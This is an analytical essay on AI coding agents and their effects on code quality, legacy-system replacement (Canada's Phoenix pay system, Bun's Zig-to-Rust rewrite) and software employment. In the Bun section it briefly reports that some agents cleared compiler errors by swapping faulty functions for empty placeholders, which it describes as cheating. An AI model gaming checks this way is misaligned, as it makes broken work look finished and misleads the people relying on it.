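Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, checked the open-source projects studied by Agarwal and colleagues for files of instructions to agents, such as coding conventions and rules of behaviour. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose 1.7 times as much in the projects without instructions. Both groups made more commits, so the instructions did not seem to eliminate the gain in speed.

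The instructions may not explain the whole difference, because careful teams are probably more likely to write them and might have kept their code simpler anyway. In a separate sample of company projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams had never updated 74% of the instruction files after adding them. Better preparation reduced the problem but did not remove it, since complexity still rose by 27% in the open-source projects with instructions.

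Sources disagree about whether good engineering practices protect a company from problems when it adopts AI. DORA concluded in 2025 that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. Faros says that companies with strong practices suffered as much as the others, and argues that surveys like DORA's miss problems that appear after the code is finished. DORA's view is supported by the open-source results, which measure code instead of opinions. But a company can have excellent practices for human programmers and still give its agents no instructions, so good practices may help only once a team has adapted them to agents.

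The choice of agent matters too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents with ones from people. It found that the agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and later maintenance. An average for "AI-written code" can therefore combine one tool that does as well as people with another that does much worse.

The state of the existing code also matters. Thomas's *Your AI Agent Has a Code Quality Problem* describes a study in which six models reorganised 5,000 files and broke well-structured code 15–30% less often than messy code. CodeScene's *AI Coding Assistants Increase Defect Risk by 30% in Unhealthy Code* (2026) presents the same research as a warning about AI. CodeScene sells tools for measuring code quality, and comparing clean and messy code doesn't show that people would have broken the messy code less often.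 But the finding suggests a possible spiral in which agents make code messier and then make more mistakes because of the mess.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated teams of people and agents under 432 sets of assumptions about factors such as the agents' ability, their price and the cost of a defect. For each set, a computer searched for the team that delivered the required features at the lowest total cost. On average, the teams it found spent 61% of their agent budget on finding defects, which suggests that extensive checking would be worth paying for. With the most capable and cheapest agents, the human developers typically spent 88–90% of their coding time fixing defects and left most new features to the agents.

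These numbers depend on Herbold's assumptions, and no real team has tested them. Checking takes so much of the budget because defects that reach users are the largest cost in the model. A company whose customers cannot leave may bear only part of that cost. It would then save money by checking less than the teams in the model do, even though its users would be worse off.

### How many defects reach users

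As in Angel's example, code can improve while the total number of defects rises. If agents cut defects per change by 30% but the number of changes triples, total defects rise to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 times their earlier level. Defects per change would have to fall by at least two thirds to keep the total from rising.

Users encounter only the defects that a team fails to remove before release. In the table below, the team starts with 1,000 changes, 10 defects per 100 changes, and checks that catch half the defects.

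| | Before agents | With agents, same checking | With agents, better checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Defects per 100 changes | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Total defects introduced | 100 | 210 | 210 |
| Share removed before release | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Defects that reach users | 50 | 105 | 42 |

With the same checking, users get 2.1 times as many defects. If the team removes about 76% of defects before release, users get the same number as before. If it removes 80%, they get fewer, despite the extra changes. Randomised testing and security audits could plausibly raise the share removed to 80%, but people would still have to make sure that 168 defects get fixed instead of 50.

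Published studies don't show which column describes most companies. The company that ordered its engineers to double their output reverted a slightly smaller share of its changes. This is consistent with fewer defects per change, but many defects don't lead to a revert. Faros's monthly incident data suggest total failures have risen.

Much software was already poor before AI began writing it. *State of Software 2026* (2026), by Software Improvement Group, finds that 86% of the code it examined falls below the company's recommended maintainability rating. The company sells code assessments, and a stricter rating makes more software look poor. It also estimates that AI wrote only 1.9% of the code that large organisations are running. Even if all of that code were poor, about 86% of the human-written code would be too. The report also finds roughly twice as many security violations in AI-written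 code, so software could get worse as AI writes more of it, unless agents improve or companies check their code more carefully.

The effect on each user depends on which programs get the extra changes. If the 2,000 extra changes in the example go into new programs that few people use, users of the old program get 30% fewer defects, even with the same checking. If they all go into the old program, its users get 105 defects instead of 50, along with any new features the changes add.

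## Whether old systems can now be replaced

Coding agents can translate a large program into another programming language in days if its owners have the code, thorough tests and someone who understands the program well. Banks and governments often lack at least one of these for the old systems they most want to replace. Their replacement projects can also fail because of problems that faster coding doesn't solve, such as rules nobody has agreed on and records that were already wrong.

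### Why companies feared rewrites

In *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000), the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". His main example was Netscape, which made an early web browser. After version 4.0, the company started again and took almost three years to get a new version ready for public testing. Its market share collapsed in the meantime.

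Spolsky thought old code looks messy partly because it contains so many repairs. A simple function that displays a window may grow to two pages because it also handles a computer that is low on memory, or a user who pulls out a floppy disk at the wrong moment. Each of those faults may have taken weeks of use to find, and the fix may be a single unexplained line. Programmers who rewrite the program from scratch lose these fixes, so their customers have to discover the same faults again.

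The other danger was delay, because a company in the middle of a rewrite can't respond to its competitors. Microsoft once abandoned a rewrite of Word but lost only money, because it had kept working on the old version. Spolsky advised tidying old code gradually instead. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, mostly agreed and noted that Linux kernel developers also tend to turn old code into new code step by step.

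Agents greatly weaken the argument about delay. They also weaken the argument about lost knowledge if the replacement is a line-by-line translation, which keeps strange lines of code even if nobody remembers what they are for. A fresh design loses those lines, so the argument still applies to it.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It chose a commercial program, PeopleSoft, and hired IBM to help adapt it into a new system called Phoenix.

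The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) traces the failure to decisions by the managers in charge. They had a budget of C$155 million to build and introduce the software, but in 2012 IBM estimated the cost at C$274 million. Without asking for more money, they removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including the handling of retroactive pay, and put fewer people on the project.

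The auditors examined 111 of the 984 functions that Phoenix was supposed to have at launch. Thirty were missing. About a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. Nobody had tested the system as a whole either. The managers had planned to try it in one department first, while the old system went on paying people, but they cancelled this pilot in June 2015. Phoenix had major defects at the time, and a later pilot would have delayed the launch.

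Phoenix began paying people in February 2016. On one payday in April 2017, about 51% of employees had errors in their pay. At the end of that June, the government had yet to correct more than $520 million in overpayments and underpayments. It had expected Phoenix to save about $70 million a year, largely by replacing some 1,200 pay-processing jobs with 550.

Cheaper programming might have helped with Phoenix's budget, but it would not have prevented managers from launching without a pilot. Suppose the project's costs had followed the schedule in *The Mythical Man-Month*, with a sixth spent on coding. Free coding would have cut IBM's estimate only to $228 million, still far too much. If agents had made coding ten times as fast and testing five times as fast, the estimate would have fallen to about $123 million, and the managers would have had less reason to drop functions.

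The government now plans to replace Phoenix with a system called Dayforce. According to HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce*, which summarizes a 2026 report by the Auditor General, the pay centre still had a backlog of more than 233,000 transactions in September 2025. Planning will last until June 2027. The preliminary estimate for Dayforce is more than $4.2 billion, excluding some of the cost of moving departments to it. The project covers personnel records as well as pay, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Phoenix's budget.

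A central lesson of Phoenix was to simplify the pay rules before launching another system. But the government and the unions have not agreed on simpler rules, so the government is paying for additions to Dayforce to handle the existing ones. Agents could write those additions faster, but the government and the unions would still have to agree on simpler rules to make the additions unnecessary.

### Bun's move to another language

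Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, was much easier to rewrite and had excellent tests. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code. Anthropic's model also did most of the rewriting, so the company had a strong interest in the project succeeding.

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves when the program has finished with it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release it too early, the program may crash. Rust releases much of the memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that release memory wrongly.

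Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun by hand would take three engineers a year, during which they could do nothing else for its users. In May 2026 he tried it with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5:

1. **Preparation.** Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory, and other agents checked their answers.
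2. **Trial.** Agents translated three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for mistakes and another made the corrections.
3. **A false start.** When Sumner began the full translation, the agents disrupted each other's work within about two minutes by running Git commands. He banned those commands and divided 64 agents among four copies of the code.
4. **Translation.** The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of it worked.
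5. **Compiler errors.** The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed in batches. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, and Sumner had to change their instructions to stop this.
6. **Tests.** The agents fixed failures until every test passed on macOS, Windows and Linux, each on two kinds of processor.

Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, 11 days after starting. The reviewing agents had seen only each change, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One found code that compiled without errors but released memory that another part of the program would still use.

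At Anthropic's normal prices, the AI usage before the merge would have cost about $165,000. That is $55,000 for each of the three engineers Sumner thought he would otherwise need for a year. But the $165,000 leaves out Sumner's own time, the computers that ran the tests and everything after the merge. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, guessed that a continuing cost of $10,000 a day would have brought the total close to $800,000 by late July. At that price, the rewrite might have saved little or no money, although it would still have saved a lot of time.

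### Why the tests were decisive

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun can run. They check what Bun does when it runs a program, so they work whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and an agent that misunderstood a function could have made the same mistake in both the function and its test.

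The tests also defined what Bun should do, so nobody had to decide that again. Sumner still needed to know the program well enough to write a good guide and notice when the agents were cheating. The Pragmatic Engineer's conditions for repeating the feat include a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely good tests, and a willingness to spend heavily on AI without knowing how well it will work.

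Sumner also asked for a translation that closely followed the old design, leaving improvements until later. Anyone who understood the Zig code could therefore follow the Rust code. In Naur's terms, the programmers kept their theory of the program even though they replaced all the Zig code.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubted that the tests were good enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why they should catch the mistakes in a million new lines when they had missed so many in the old ones. The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, faults in things that had worked before, and the tests missed all of them. One came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. Sumner's team has fixed all 19.

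The agents were copying a program that mostly worked, so the tests only had to catch differences between the copy and the original, not every fault. Many careless mistakes in a translation break something ordinary that the tests already cover. The regressions that the tests missed were mostly subtler, such as an instruction that looks almost the same in both languages but that Rust leaves out of the finished program.

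### Bun after the rewrite

By July the new version had fixed 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig version. In a test where Bun prepared the same project for use 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. These improvements don't all come from Rust. Kelley argues that Bun's team could have made many of them in Zig if it had put in the work, and Sumner himself attributes some of the reduction in the program's size to later changes. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner, but he also admits he doubted that AI could manage the translation at all.

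The most useful outside evidence comes from Prisma, a company that hosts other people's programs on Bun. Prisma tested both versions of Bun by repeatedly reading the same stored file. On the Zig version, memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds and kept growing until the system shut the program down. The Rust version completed 4,096 rounds and never used more than about 118 megabytes.

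Prisma had also found that when it paused and resumed a program, the Zig version could keep waiting for database connections that no longer existed, while the Rust version recovered. Prisma was about to launch a service on the version it chose, so it had a practical reason to choose the one that worked. It claims only that these particular failures went away.

Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files, which supports Anthropic's account. The program was running on millions of devices, so users would probably have quickly noticed an error that affected most of them.

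The public release took much longer than the translation. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists missed dates beginning on 7 July and describes more than 5,000 pull requests waiting for a decision. Piirainen also doubts that Rust made Bun safe, because the new code contained so many blocks marked "unsafe", in which the compiler can't guarantee that the program uses memory correctly. These blocks made up about 4% of the Rust code in July. Some are unavoidable, since Bun relies on libraries in other languages.

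Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The team had also added many functions, so the translation did not cause all of the delay. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues, including those fixed in earlier updates to version 1.3. Even if the whole period from 3 May to 20 August is counted, the rewrite took less than four months, compared with Sumner's estimate of a year by hand.

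The team has kept improving the new code since then. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) reports that after three idle minutes, a typical website program was still using 1,303 megabytes of memory on the last Zig version, 222 on version 1.4.0 and 142 on version 1.4.1. Bun 1.4.2 then fixed two regressions, at least one of them introduced in version 1.4.1. Such regressions are normal in software under active development. A few months of steady releases are encouraging, but they can't show how easy the code will be to change in ten years.

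### Copies that work with existing programs

A replacement is easier to adopt if its users don't have to change anything else. Bun was designed as a substitute for Node.js, the most widely used tool for running JavaScript outside a browser. Bun's developers measure their progress with Node's tests. Jarred and colleagues report that Bun passed 1,450 of the test files at version 1.2.0 and 3,743 at version 1.4.0.

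Several parts of Bun now pass 97% of the Node tests that cover them, but a small gap can still matter. Suppose a company's program relies on 50 separate behaviours, and each has a 97% chance of working the same way in the substitute. The chance that all 50 work is 0.97^50, or about 22%. The chance is higher for real programs, because tests include many rare cases and the developers fix common problems first. But the company has to find out which of its programs are affected before it can switch.

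Bun has since added a translation of Microsoft's program for checking TypeScript code, included in version 1.4.3. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the translation passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. It checked the 10,947 files of a well-known code editor in 1.75 seconds, while Microsoft's version took 5.88 seconds at a faster setting than its usual one.

Both cases depended on what the owners of the original had published, since Node and TypeScript have open code and tests. A company that sells a closed product can keep its tests private, and usually has good reason to. Agents can still learn how a product behaves by experimenting with it, as they did with AWS Emulator, or rebuild a program without seeing its code, as they did in the MirrorCode tests. But they can only copy behaviour that they think to try. After finishing the first version, the makers of a copy also have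 to keep updating it to match changes in the original.

### Why old business systems are harder

Many banks and governments still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. Agents can translate these programs into a modern language, so employers no longer need COBOL programmers to maintain them, but translation doesn't explain why the old rules exist. For example, a program might add $12.40 to the pay of some night workers without anyone knowing why. The payment might come from a union agreement that still applies, from one that ended twenty years ago, or from a mistake. The translated program will also add $12.40, and the employer still won't know whether it owes the money.

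One way to test a new program is to give it and the old one the same past records and compare the results. This works well if the old results were right, as Bun's mostly were. But a new system that exactly matched Phoenix, Canada's federal pay system, would be a failure, because half of the government's employees have errors in their pay. Somebody first has to establish the correct pay for each disputed case.

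Even when a new system's results closely match the old one's, people still have to resolve the differences. If a new pay system calculated the same pay as a reliable old one for 99.9% of 290,000 employees, the other 290 would get a different amount each payday. AI agents could group the differences and suggest causes, but someone who knows the pay agreements would have to decide which system was right, and the employer might owe money either way.

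Part of the old system may not be in the code. Canada's pay advisers did many things by hand that Phoenix was supposed to automate, so a perfect translation of the 40-year-old program would have missed them. The government was cutting many of the advisers' jobs while it built Phoenix. When people who know the unwritten rules leave, their employer loses the best check on whether a new system is correct.

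Errors in the data can also survive a perfect translation of the code. According to HR Reporter, Canada's Auditor General has warned that mistakes in the unresolved transactions could carry over into Dayforce unless the government clears those transactions first. If the system has the wrong starting date for an employee's promotion, it will calculate the wrong pay even if its code is correct. An agent may detect that two records conflict, but it may need a signed letter or a manager's memory to find out which is right.

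The law keeps changing while a system is being replaced. If a tax rule changes while an employer is running both the old and new systems, programmers have to make and check the change in each. Agents reduce the work each change takes, and fewer rules change during a faster project, but this helps less when the planning alone takes years.

Other evidence on AI and older code is less encouraging than Bun's success. At the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, AI had no clear effect on output in older projects. The insurer in Activant's example used AI only to move a database, which was one part of a replacement.

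Announcements about modernising old systems often describe projects at an early stage. A translated program may not run, may run but fail on real records, or may handle last month's records but fail at the end of the tax year. The strongest evidence that a replacement works is that an organisation has relied on it for a full year and switched the old system off. Bun has passed several of these stages but has been out for less than four months, and Dayforce is still a plan.

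### Replacing software that a company buys

Agents also make it cheaper for a company to write its own version of a product it rents. Suppose a company pays $50,000 a year for a program that tracks its equipment. Agents could build a version with just the functions the company uses for $20,000, including staff time. If upkeep costs $40,000 a year, the company saves $10,000 a year and recovers the $20,000 in two years. If upkeep costs $60,000 a year, the company loses money every year, even if building the program were free.

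Upkeep includes fixing security flaws, updating the program when laws change, and providing help when it stops working. A seller spreads these costs across all its customers, while a company with its own program pays them all itself. Agents reduce the costs for both. So a company gains most from replacing a product with its own program when the product is expensive, the company uses only a small part of it, and it can tolerate occasional failures.

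Prisma faced a similar choice, although Bun is free. It had fixed some of Bun's memory leaks and could have kept a private version with its own repairs, but it decided against this because every repair made that version harder to maintain. Prisma employs experts in this kind of software and still preferred to share the upkeep with others. A company with less expertise has even more reason to share it, unless its needs are unusual or the seller charges far more than the upkeep is worth.

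### Which parts of lock-in are code

So far, agents have reduced lock-in most where it comes from code. They can help with its other causes, but people still have to supply facts, reach agreements or accept responsibility.

| What keeps an organisation on its old system | What agents can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Translate it or write a compatible version | Decide which old behaviour to keep |
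| Data | Convert it and find records that disagree | Find out which record is right |
| Rules and contracts | Program the rules and explain their effects | Negotiate with unions, regulators and sellers |
| Training | Imitate familiar screens and answer questions | Learn new routines while doing their normal work |
| Risk | Compare old and new results in millions of cases | Choose when to switch and answer for mistakes |

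How much of the difficulty lies in the code varies greatly between projects. For Bun, almost all of it did. Its users could keep running their own programs, and the team had no union agreements to renegotiate or personnel records to correct. For Canada's pay system, the additions that handle the old rules will cost at least $4 million a year. At that minimum, they would cost $40 million over ten years, or just under 1% of the $4.2 billion estimate. The project includes other programming, but its cost would hardly change if agents wrote these additions for free.

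People replacing an old system are most likely to underestimate the risk, because a careful switch looks wasteful until something goes wrong. Canada has shortened its move to Dayforce by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two pay systems at once. But running both lets the government find mistakes before they affect people's pay. AI agents could make that period much cheaper by doing most of the work of comparing the two systems' results. The government could then afford to keep the check it gave up when it cancelled the Phoenix pilot.

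## Whether the savings mean fewer people or more software

If agents halve the number of people a system needs, a company can cut its staff by half or keep everyone and build twice as many systems. Across the economy, the outcome depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. Total software employment can therefore grow even as each system needs fewer people.

### How demand affects the number of jobs

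Economists measure how buyers respond to price changes with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. A 1% fall in price makes people buy about 0.5% more if *e* is 0.5, and about 1.5% more if *e* is 1.5.

Suppose programmers become *A* times as productive, so each piece of software takes 1/*A* as much work and its price falls in step. Customers then buy *A*^*e* times as much. Multiplying the amount of software by the work each piece takes gives the change in total labour:

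*A*^*e* × 1/*A* = *A*^(*e* − 1)

If an industry has ten systems with 100 people on each, and productivity doubles, each system needs 50 people. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers want about 28 systems, and the industry employs about 1,400 people, 41% more than before. At 0.5, they want about 14 systems, and employment falls by 29%, to about 700. At 1, employment stays the same.

The size of the change depends heavily on how we measure productivity. Demirer and colleagues estimated that three generations of AI tools together multiplied lines of code by 17.3 but releases by only 1.3.

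| What *A* measures | *A* | Change in jobs if *e* = 0.5 | Change in jobs if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks (the most that Chen and Stratton's estimates allow) | 1.12 | −6% | +6% |
| Releases | 1.3 | −12% | +14% |
| The example above | 2 | −29% | +41% |
| Commits | 2.8 | −40% | +67% |
| Lines of code | 17.3 | −76% | +316% |

Customers pay for software they can use, so releases and completed tasks are much better measures of output than lines of code. By those measures, AI tools like those available up to early 2026 would change employment only modestly, whether up or down.

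The formula also assumes that wages stay the same, that labour is the only cost and that sellers pass on all their savings. Companies also pay for AI, and Spawn spends far more on tokens than on staff. Suppose productivity doubles, but the tokens for each system cost a quarter of what the whole system used to cost. The price then falls by only 25%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 54% more software, and employment falls by 23% instead of rising by 41%. Employment falls by the same amount if tokens are free but sellers keep half of the saving as profit, as vendors with locked-in customers might.

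Nobody has a reliable figure for how elastic demand for software is. Crane and Soto (*AI and Coder Employment*, 2026) think it is more likely to be elastic in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. The flat use of new phone apps suggests that demand for small consumer programs has been inelastic so far. Demand for business software could be more elastic. For example, a factory that tracks its stock on paper might buy its first inventory system if the price halved.

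### What happened after compilers

Programmers have become much more productive before. In the 1950s, they began to use compilers and other tools that produced machine instructions automatically. The computer scientist Grace Hopper (1955) wrote that automatic coding might someday "replace the coder or release him to become a programmer". She expected that once a computer assembled programs from routines people had already checked, the only faults left would be in the logic of the original problem statement.

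Brooks reported that high-level languages raised productivity fivefold. By the formula, a gain of that size would have cut employment by 55% if the elasticity were 0.5 and more than doubled employment if it were 1.5.

Software development barely existed as an occupation in 1950. By 2025 the US had 1,717,800 software developers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Official categories have changed too much for a simple count by decade, but employers complained of shortages early on. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) describes warnings of a shortage in the industry press during the 1950s and 1960s, when IBM was advertising for programmers in the *New York Times*. Ensmenger and Aspray, who study the history of computing, cite a 1961 article on the "gap in programming support" and a 1997 US government report on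 the shortage of information technology workers.

However, better hardware also made computing cheaper. Brooks estimated in 1986 that hardware performance per dollar had grown about a millionfold in 30 years. Each cheaper generation of computers brought in customers who needed programs. So the growth in jobs doesn't show how much more software people would have bought if programming alone had become cheaper.

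It is also unclear whether compilers put many dedicated coders out of work. *The Myth of the Coder* reports almost no evidence that coding and programming were different jobs in practice; the same people usually did both. Early managers tried to separate the two, expecting coding to be routine work for the women who had previously calculated gunnery tables, but it required a deep understanding of the machine. If few people worked only as coders, compilers mostly removed one of programmers' tasks, and their history is weak evidence of what happens to people whose whole job disappears.

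Cash machines are a useful comparison because they took over much of an existing job. Bank tellers no longer had to hand out most of the cash, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, partly for that reason and partly because regulations changed. Crane and Soto show that the number of US tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980. But it would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of banks' staff.

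### When the tool can do the new work too

Compilers translated programs, but people still had to decide what each program should do, test it and fix it. When customers wanted more programs, companies had to hire more people. AI agents can do some of this work, so a rise in demand may create fewer jobs than it did in the past.

The formula allows for this through a larger *A*, but very large values give results that are hard to believe. If productivity rises a hundredfold and the elasticity stays at 1.5, employment grows tenfold and customers buy 1,000 times as much software. A hospital can't use 1,000 times as many programs, however cheap they are. As software gets cheaper, the elasticity will probably fall below 1 eventually, and further productivity gains will then reduce employment. Agents could delay this by using software themselves, as they do with Scion. But if they eventually do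 every part of the job, extra demand will create no work for people.

Amazon is an early example of how AI may change developers' work. Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, suggested in June 2024 that most developers might stop coding within 24 months. Two years later, in Platformer's interview *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, he said Amazon had come close. He said developers on teams that rely heavily on AI now spend more time thinking about the product and overseeing the deployment of new versions. Amazon is trying to automate more of the deployment work. Deciding what to build may remain human work for longer, and Garman can't imagine when an agent could create one of Amazon's main storage services from a one-line request.

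### Jobs for programmers since 2022

US employment in programming is still growing, but much more slowly than before. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used a broad definition of "coders" that includes web developers and database administrators and covered about 5.7 million people in 2022. The number of coders grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 1% a year afterwards.

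To separate this from a slump in the technology industry, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if every industry had kept the same share of coders on its staff. The actual number of coders fell behind that figure by about 3% a year, or roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. They do not claim that AI eliminated those jobs, since many of the people would have found other work and AI may not be the cause.

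One rival explanation is a tax change. From 2022, US companies had to spread deductions for research costs, which usually included developers' pay, over several years. That made developers more expensive to employ, but the shortfall also appears in industries with few coders, where the change should have mattered less. Another explanation is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic. The calculation removes this effect only if companies then cut all kinds of staff equally, but a company that had hired too many programmers would presumably cut programmers first.

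The timing is also evidence against coding agents as the original cause, since the gap widened mainly from the middle of 2024 and agents came into use in 2025. Crane and Soto point out that companies might stop hiring because they expect AI to replace workers, even before it makes anyone more productive. If so, some of the missing jobs result from managers' expectations, and companies may have to hire again if those expectations were wrong.

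Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, found that US postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. But software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because one posting may lead to several hires or none.

Official projections of software developer employment have fallen. O*NET's *National Employment Trends* projects a 16% rise, from 1,693,800 developers in 2024 to 1,961,400 in 2034. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects a 10% rise from 2025, to 1,892,600 in 2035. The Bureau separately counts "computer programmers", who mainly write and test code, and it earlier projected that their number would fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034.

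These projections are weak evidence about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the bureau assumes productivity will grow as it has before, with only cautious adjustments for new technology. If agents improve as fast as they did in 2026, that assumption will be wrong.

### Fewer jobs for young developers

Young workers have fared worse than these averages suggest. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths grew by 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it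 had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, and they were no more likely than before to lose or leave their jobs. The figures cover many occupations besides software, but the pattern for developers is similar. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same companies had grown by 6–12%.

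Critics have offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Education is harder to rule out. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but only about 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees. A weak market for graduates could therefore explain much of the gap. But AI may itself have weakened that market, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

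The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that young workers in exposed jobs had fallen behind in a national survey too, but that their number had hardly changed. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers found that employers in the US and UK began hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs in 2022. That was well before coding agents could do a junior developer's work, so agents can't have started the decline, though they may have deepened it since.

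Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that 69.3% of US software development postings in early 2026 were for senior roles, compared with about 14% of postings for all jobs. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings over the previous year, almost the same as their existing share, so the recovery barely changed that share. New graduates are adapting by concentrating on AI skills, according to Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026).

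### Amazon's cuts and hires

Amazon eliminated roughly 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and June 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has written that AI will "reduce our total corporate workforce". But the company was also taking on 11,000 interns and new graduates in 2026.

Jassy's prediction doesn't show that AI caused the cuts. Corporate jobs include far more than engineering, and Amazon may have had too many managers or unprofitable projects. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, attributes part of the technology industry's weak hiring to overstaffing during the post-pandemic boom, according to CIO Dive. Executives may also prefer to credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, especially if their company sells AI.

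Amazon could also have cut the 30,000 jobs to free up money for data centres and other investment, but the savings would have covered only a small part of the $200 billion it planned to spend in 2026. If each person cost $300,000 a year, the cuts would save $9 billion a year, or 4.5% of that amount. They might still have pleased investors.

Garman argues that young employees are the cheapest, have no bad habits to unlearn and are willing to use new tools. He has called replacing them with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard". The 11,000 hires are better evidence than his remark, because Amazon has to pay them. But that figure includes interns, who usually leave after a few months, and Amazon did not say how many of the recruits would write software. Subtracting the 11,000 from the 30,000 cuts would therefore be misleading.

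### How many people each system needs

None of these figures measures the smallest team that can build a given system, because a company can shrink its teams and start more of them, or close some products and keep its other teams the same size.

Chen and Stratton found no clear change in engineering employment or completed projects, which is the closest we have to evidence across many companies. If firms had needed far fewer people for each system, we would expect them to have cut staff or finished more projects. So most firms had probably not made their teams much smaller by spring 2026.

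Headcount can grow along with output per person. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, pull request figures imply that the number of active developers grew by nearly half. Some of them may have been employees who did not write code before they had AI, so the company may not have hired that many engineers.

Direct evidence of small teams comes only from individual projects such as Scion, which seven people built. Such projects can show that a system needs fewer people well before employment figures show it, because most managers would rather give spare engineers another project than dismiss them and risk having to replace them.

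### Where experienced engineers will come from

Companies that hire fewer beginners save money now but may run short of experienced engineers later. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* calls this the skill pipeline problem. The problem also affects the beginners who do get hired, who may learn less if an agent solves their problems for them and may not notice that their skills are declining.

Beginners traditionally learned a large system by making small changes to it. Cooper notes that open-source projects often set aside tasks that require little understanding of the program, so newcomers have somewhere to start. Agents now do these tasks well. Newcomers also learn from experienced colleagues who review their code or program alongside them. At the company that doubled its output, about a third of pull requests no longer had a human reviewer, so developers had fewer chances to learn this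 way.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest why experience may become more valuable even as beginners find fewer jobs. They distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge. If AI replaces codified knowledge and makes tacit knowledge more useful, companies will want more people with experience but give fewer people the chance to gain it.

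A single company has little reason to solve this problem. Suppose a company spends $100,000 more on a junior engineer during training than the engineer's work is worth, then gains $40,000 a year afterward. It recovers the cost in two and a half years, but if the engineer leaves after one, it loses $60,000 and a competitor gets a trained employee. Each company would therefore prefer that the others do the training. Amazon can afford to train more people than most, partly because it has so many jobs to promote them into.

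Any shortage of experienced engineers would develop slowly. Suppose an industry has 100 of them, each of whom trains for eight years and then works for 25. Four retire every year and four newly trained people replace them. If companies cut junior hiring by a fifth, the number of experienced engineers stays at 100 for eight years. After that, only 3.2 people a year finish training. Ten years later the industry has 92 experienced engineers, and eventually it has 80.

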